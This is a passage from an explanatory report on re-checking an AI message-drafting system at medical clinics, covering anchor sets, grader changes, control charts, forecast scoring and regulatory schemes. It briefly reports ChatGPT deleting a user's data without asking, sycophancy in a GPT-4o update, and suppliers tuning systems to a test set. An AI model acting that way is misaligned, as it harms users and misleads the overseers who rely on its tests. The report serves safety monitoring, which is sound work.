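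Because both models receive the same messages, the managers can compare them using just the messages where one fails and the other doesn't. Suppose both models fail on 30 messages, only the old one fails on another 20, and only the new one fails on another 5. If the models were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 20 to 5 would occur about four times in 1,000.

Because the anchor set consists of hard messages, an estimate of the failure rate in use has to come from the fresh sample. If a new model does better on the anchor set but the failure rate in the fresh sample stays the same, either patients are sending riskier messages or the model has new weaknesses that the anchor set misses. Running the old model on the fresh sample too would distinguish the two.

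Anchor messages also become outdated, such as when doctors stop prescribing a drug that many of the messages mention. The clinics could replace a fifth of the set each year and run both the old and new sets in that round. Statistical offices do something similar when they change the basket of goods behind a price index.

### Changing a grader or a definition

Changing the grader can make an unchanged system look as if it has changed. Suppose the clinics replace their grader, which catches 80% of dangerous drafts and wrongly flags 0.5% of sound ones, with one that catches 90% and wrongly flags 0.2%. On the same month's drafts, the two graders give these results.

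| | Old grader | New grader |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts flagged | 1,159 | 580 |
| Flags that clinicians confirm | 160 | 180 |
| Confirmed flags divided by the share the grader catches | 200 | 200 |

A manager who plotted flags would think that failures had halved, and one who plotted confirmed flags would think they had risen by an eighth. To avoid this, the clinics should run both graders on the same drafts for at least one round and report both results. They can then restate the old figures by running the new grader on saved drafts from earlier rounds. Williams and colleagues recalculated GPT-5's scores on hard prompts in this way because OpenAI had changed its graders since the original report.

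If the clinics have not kept the old drafts, they can multiply the old confirmed counts by 180/160, or 1.125. That ratio is valid only for one mix of failures, so each failure mode needs its own ratio. A supplier might withdraw the old grader before the clinics can run it alongside the new one. The drafts with clinicians' labels would then be the only link between the old series and the new one, which is a good reason to keep them.

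A new definition needs the same treatment. Suppose 200 of last round's drafts were dangerous under the old definition and 230 under a stricter new one, and 210 of this round's are dangerous under the new one. The number fell by 9% under the new definition, but comparing 210 with the original 200 would wrongly show a 5% rise. The managers should keep the original figure beside the restated one, with the date and the reason for the change, so that nobody can make past results look better without others noticing.

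### Limits, triggers and dates

Each condition on the forecast needs a limit and an action that follows when the system crosses it.

| Assumption | Limit | Action |
|---|---|---|
| The model is the one the clinics tested | Any new version number | Keep using the old version until the new one has gone through the anchor set and a replay |
| New symptoms account for 20% to 30% of messages | Two weeks in a row outside that range | Reweight the forecast |
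| Patients send no common new type of message | 1% of messages fit no existing type | Test the new type separately |
| Clinicians have time to read | More than 40 drafts an hour on any shift | Hold drafts back until more clinicians are available |
| Clinicians miss about 70% of dangerous drafts | 50 or more misses in a batch of 60 seeded errors | Read more approved drafts again and look for the cause |

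Managers should agree in advance on what to do when a limit is crossed and name the person who will do it. Otherwise, somebody will probably have a good reason to treat the case as an exception.

The limit for seeded errors is 50 misses in 60 (83%), and a stricter one would cause frequent false alarms. If the true miss rate is 70%, a batch will contain 50 or more misses about 1.4% of the time. With one seeded error per 1,000 drafts, the clinics complete a batch every nine days, so they would get a false alarm about once in two years. If the miss rate rose to 85%, each batch would have a 72% chance of revealing it.

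A review on a fixed date can find changes that no trigger measures, but only after a delay. Suppose an unmeasured change causes 20 more escaped failures a month. If reviewers notice the change at the first review after it happens, a six-month schedule will leave it undiscovered for three months on average and let through 60 more dangerous replies. Quarterly reviews would reduce that to 30. The clinics need both triggers and scheduled reviews, and the time between reviews should depend on how much harm they are willing to leave undiscovered.

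### Control charts and repeated testing

A control chart helps distinguish a drifting rate from ordinary variation. It plots a count over time between two limits, usually three standard deviations above and below the long-run average. Clinicians catch 60 dangerous drafts in a typical month, so if failures arise independently, the standard deviation is $\sqrt{60}$, about 7.7, and the limits are 37 and 83. As long as nothing changes, the count will fall outside these limits about once in 400 months.

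With 20 failure modes and weekly counts, however, the clinics would plot 1,040 points a year. Limits at three standard deviations would produce about three false alarms a year, while testing each count for a change at the usual 5% significance level would produce about 52. If one failure mode did get worse, its alarm would be one of about 53 under the 5% test, and the managers could easily learn to dismiss alarms for the same reason that clinicians miss rare errors.

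Repeating the test on the following week's drafts before acting would cut the 52 false alarms to between two and three, but it would also delay the response to a real problem by a week. For failures that could kill someone, the clinics could restrict the system during that week.

A chart with wide limits is slow to reveal small changes. If the average number of catches rose from 60 to 75, a month would have only a 16% chance of exceeding 83, so the chart would take about six months on average to show the rise. A cumulative sum chart is faster because it adds up small excesses. Each month, the managers add the count minus 67 (about halfway between 60 and 75) to a running total, which they reset to zero if it goes negative, and they investigate if it passes 20. Counts of 74, 77 and 73 would bring the total to 7, 17 and then 23, raising an alarm in the third month even though no count exceeded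 83.

The limits are also too narrow if failures cluster. If the variance is twice what it would be if failures were independent, the count will fall outside 37 to 83 about one month in 30 instead of one in 400. The clinics should therefore base the limits on the variation they have seen over a year or more. For ChatGPT, the typical failure rate varied more from week to week than between models, so limits based on independence would have produced many alarms.

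The number of dangerous drafts that clinicians catch can fall because the model has improved or because clinicians have become less careful. A second chart, showing how many dangerous drafts the grader finds before review, distinguishes these causes. If the grader's count stays near 160 while the clinicians' count falls from 60 to 35, the clinicians' review has become worse.

### Recording forecasts and scoring them

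Before a release, the clinics should write down a forecast and a range for each failure mode, when they will check it and how they will score it. Otherwise they could later choose the month or the measure that makes the forecast look best. Williams and colleagues fixed their checking period for GPT-5.4 at 7 to 21 days after release. A buyer might add a second period three months later, since reviewers' habits may take longer to change.

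After several rounds, the scores show how far to trust the next forecast. If the managers gave 90% ranges for 20 outcomes and only 12 fell inside, their ranges are too narrow. If outcomes are typically 1.3 times the forecasts, the managers can multiply new forecasts by 1.3 until they find the cause.

Choosing between versions by their test results is one source of such bias. Suppose the clinics try five sets of instructions that all have a true failure rate of 0.1%, and test each on 20,000 messages. Each should produce about 20 failures, but the luckiest of the five will produce about 15 on average. If the clinics choose that version and use its result as the forecast, they will predict 0.075% and then see 0.1%, even though the test was fair and nothing changed. They can avoid this by testing the chosen version again on new messages and using that result instead.

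A forecast can also look wrong because people acted on it. If the managers respond to a forecast of 140 by adding a program that checks doses, fewer failures will escape. The record should therefore state which checks the forecast assumes.

### Finding new failures in users' reactions

Some failures will be missing from the list until users encounter them. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI looks for these in ChatGPT conversations from users who allow such use of their data. Language models search for conversations in which the user becomes more upset, discouraged or annoyed. They then assess whether something ChatGPT did caused the change, quote the evidence, and group the cases to show which problems recur.

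A user asked ChatGPT for an Excel macro to delete certain data, and the request could have meant either some cells or whole rows. ChatGPT wrote code that deleted whole rows, without asking or making a backup, and the user reported losing all their data. A grader reading only the code might well have passed it. In another case, ChatGPT ended eight replies in a row with the same offer instead of doing the next step. No single reply was a serious fault, so a grader that labels one reply at a time would probably miss the pattern.

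The method is good for finding kinds of failure but cannot measure how common they are. Models were about twice as likely to break OpenAI's published rules for them in conversations where the user's mood worsened as in other conversations. If such conversations made up a tenth of the total, they would contain only about 18% of the violations. The search would also tend to miss failures that please people, such as the flattery in the GPT-4o update of April 2025, or a wrong dose for which a patient may thank the model.

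Sheahan found that the models reproduced known differences between GPT-4o, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 without being told what to look for. This is encouraging for common problems but weak evidence about rare ones. More capable models did better on a test with human labels. Failures were more common in that test than in ordinary traffic, so a larger share of the models' reports would be false alarms in real use.

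OpenAI can use the findings to identify gaps in its rules and its research. The clinics could search patients' follow-up messages in the same way, and add calls from pharmacists and unplanned hospital visits to catch failures that the patient did not recognise. When they find a new failure mode, they should

- write a definition and decide whether an existing mode already covers it,
- search saved drafts from earlier rounds to estimate how common it was then,
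- add examples to the anchor set and the seeded errors, and
- include it in the next forecast.

They should not add the cases they found to the random sample, because that would inflate the failure rate.

### How regulators and companies organise the cycle

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets makers of medical devices that use AI submit a predetermined change control plan. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that the plan describe the intended changes, the methods for developing and testing them, and their likely impact. Once the FDA approves the plan, the maker can make those changes without a new application for each one (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025).

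The EU's AI Act places more emphasis on continuous review. The current text of its risk management rule, the European Commission's *Article 9*, requires providers of high-risk systems to set metrics and probability thresholds in advance and test the systems against them. Providers must also review risks throughout a system's life, using data from the post-release monitoring that the Commission's *Article 72* requires.

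The EU also has a voluntary code of practice for the most capable general-purpose models, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* covers only large-scale risks, so it would not cover wrong doses at the clinics. It was drafted on the assumption that 5 to 15 companies would be subject to its duties. Its rules on updating are closer to the design described here than those of the other schemes.

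UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products such as driverless cars, ties measurements to a safety case, which is a structured argument that the product is safe. Each safety performance indicator supports one claim in that argument and consists of a measured quantity and a threshold. If a vehicle passes too close to pedestrians more often than the threshold allows, the claim has failed and the developer must investigate, even if nobody was hurt.

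| Scheme | What triggers a new analysis | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|
| FDA change plans | A planned change triggers the maker's own tests, and a change outside the plan may need a new application | The FDA reviews the plan in advance, and the maker runs the later tests |
| EU AI Act | Regular review, new monitoring data, and substantial modification of the system | The provider itself for most listed uses, and an outside body for some biometric systems and regulated products |
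| EU code of practice | Changed abilities, tools or use, a serious incident or near miss, better evidence, or six months for a company's most capable models | The EU's AI Office, with independent evaluators who get access to the model |
| UL 4600 | An indicator crosses its threshold | An assessor independent of the development team, who may work for the same company |
| OpenAI's own rules | Training that changes a model's abilities, integrations that raise the risk, and a check at least every six months on whether reports need updating | Under its 2025 framework, an internal safety group that advises the company's leaders |
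| Anthropic's own rules | Under its policy of February 2026, a risk report every three to six months | The company, with outside reviewers in some cases |

The EU Act's main duties do not apply yet. In July 2026 the European Union postponed Article 9 until 2 December 2027 for listed sensitive uses of AI, such as hiring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. The law firm Cooley attributes the delay for the listed uses mainly to technical standards that were not ready. The postponement does not mention Article 72, so the monitoring duty formally took effect in August 2026. But it is meant to check compliance with requirements that do not yet apply, and the Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish a template for monitoring plans.

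Most systems already on the market when the Act's rules start will come under them only if their design changes significantly, so a model upgrade could bring a system under the Act for the first time. The European Commission's *Article 43*, in its wording before the July 2026 amendments, requires a new assessment after any substantial modification. For systems that continue to learn, it exempts changes that the provider specified at the first assessment. This exemption resembles the FDA's plans and has the same weakness, because it depends on how well the provider predicts the effects of its changes.

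Under the code, a developer must list the foreseeable conditions under which its case for acceptable risk would fail, and must update its report if one of them occurs. If the developer itself changes the model in a way that requires an update, it must finish the new analysis before it releases the change. Each update needs a version number and an explanation, and the AI Office must receive it within five business days. If a death involves the model, the developer must submit an initial report within 10 days. According to Cooley, the AI Office's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026.

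In all of these schemes the developer does most of the analysis, and outsiders mainly review its documents. The code comes closest to requiring scored forecasts. When a developer sets a safety margin, it must account for the limits of its assessments, for example the "historical accuracy of similar assessments". It can judge that accuracy only if it has kept its earlier forecasts and compared them with what happened.

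### Two rounds at the clinics

In March the clinics forecast that 50 wrong doses and 90 overlooked emergencies would reach patients each month. They checked this in April by running the grader on the approved drafts, having other clinicians read the ones it flagged, and adjusting for the failures it misses. They estimated 48 wrong doses and 94 overlooked emergencies, so the forecast was close for the failures on the list.

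A search of follow-up messages then found complaints from parents that a reply about their child had used the parent's own record. The approval screen showed the account holder's record, so clinicians had little chance of noticing the error. The clinics reviewed April's drafts and found about 40 such mix-ups, of which 36 had reached patients. The true total for April was therefore about 178, 27% above the forecast. The clinics added the failure mode to their list and to the anchor set, and changed the screen to show who each message was about.

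In September the supplier offered a new model, and the managers also wanted the system to draft repeat prescriptions. The clinics tested the new model alone, the old model with the prescribing tool, and both changes together. Patients would encounter only the combination, but the separate tests would help trace the cause of any problem.

They replayed a month of messages through the combined version and estimated 40 wrong doses, 80 overlooked emergencies and 40 mix-ups. The old miss rates might no longer apply, so they measured them again by planting new errors that resembled the new model's mistakes. Clinicians missed 60% of the wrong doses, up from 50%, perhaps because the remaining ones were less obvious. Clinicians still missed 90% of the emergencies, but with the new screen they missed only half of the mix-ups. The forecast was therefore 24 + 72 + 20 = 116 escaped failures a month, before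 counting prescriptions.

The clinics could not tell from old messages what patients would ask of the new tool, so they ran a pilot in which a pharmacist checked 1,000 drafted prescriptions. Two renewed a drug that a hospital had stopped, a failure rate of 0.2% (95% interval about 0.02% to 0.7%). Clinicians had missed 12 of 40 planted prescription errors, or 30%, and the managers expected 10,000 requests a month. The managers therefore forecast that six wrong prescriptions a month would reach patients (10,000 × 0.002 × 0.30), though uncertainty in the failure rate alone could raise that to as many as 22.

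The managers filed these forecasts with two limits for the new tool. Pharmacists would go back to checking every prescription if an audit found 12 or more errors in the first 3,000, or if requests exceeded 12,000 a month. At the forecast failure rate, the audit would find 12 or more errors about one time in 50.

| Escaped failures a month | March forecast | April estimate | September forecast | October estimate |
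|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong doses | 50 | 48 | 24 | 26 |
| Overlooked emergencies | 90 | 94 | 72 | 75 |
| Parent and child mixed up | Not listed | 36 | 20 | 19 |
| Wrong prescriptions | No tool | No tool | 6 | 14 |
| Total | 140 | 178 | 122 | 134 |

The October total was within 10% of the forecast, but the number of wrong prescriptions was 2.4 times the forecast. Patients who used to phone began to write instead, so there were 16,000 requests, 1.6 times as many as expected. The failure rate was 0.3% instead of 0.2%, which accounts for the remaining factor of 1.5. The audit found nine errors in the first 3,000 prescriptions, which was within the limit for errors. The number of requests exceeded its own limit, so pharmacists resumed checking every prescription.

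The clinics had to compare October's total with the restated figure for April, which included the mix-ups. On that basis, escaped failures fell from 178 to 134, or by 25%, even though the system had taken on a new and risky task. Without the mix-ups, April's total would have been 142, and October's 134 would have looked like almost no improvement.

### Cost, box-ticking and tuning to the test

A repeated analysis takes staff away from patients. For the clinics, a routine round might take just over 100 hours: about 37 to read drafts that the grader flags in a replay and among approved drafts, 17 to label replies to the anchor set, 20 to write seeded errors and 30 to update the list of failures. Clinicians spend about 10,000 hours a quarter reading drafts at a minute each, so a quarterly round would add about 1%. The first round would take much longer. A single small practice could not spread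 the work this way, so it would need a shared analysis from its supplier or a group of practices, and would have to check its own reviewers.

Some changes need less than a full round. The European Commission's code allows lighter tests at set points and does not require developers to repeat parts of an earlier assessment that are still appropriate. After a small change to the instructions, the clinics could run only the anchor set, then run a full replay if the results differ.

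Box-ticking is harder to prevent, because a careless analysis can produce the same documents as a careful one. Scoring forecasts helps, since a team that copies last year's numbers will be visibly wrong when something changes. To test whether the process catches problems, managers could also submit a deliberately worsened version of the system without telling the analysts, and see whether anyone stops it before release.

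Developers may also tune the system to the anchor set, either deliberately or by repeatedly fixing the cases it fails. The clinics can give the supplier half of the anchor messages to work with and keep the other half secret. If the new model then fails on 5 of the 500 open messages and 25 of the 500 secret ones, the supplier has mostly fixed particular cases.

Even a secret set becomes less reliable if the clinics use it to choose between many versions of a system, because some versions will do well on it by luck. The clinics can limit this by recording every use of the set, moving its messages to the open half after a few rounds, and replacing them with recent ones. A fresh random sample is still the best check, because no supplier can tune a system to messages that patients have not yet written.
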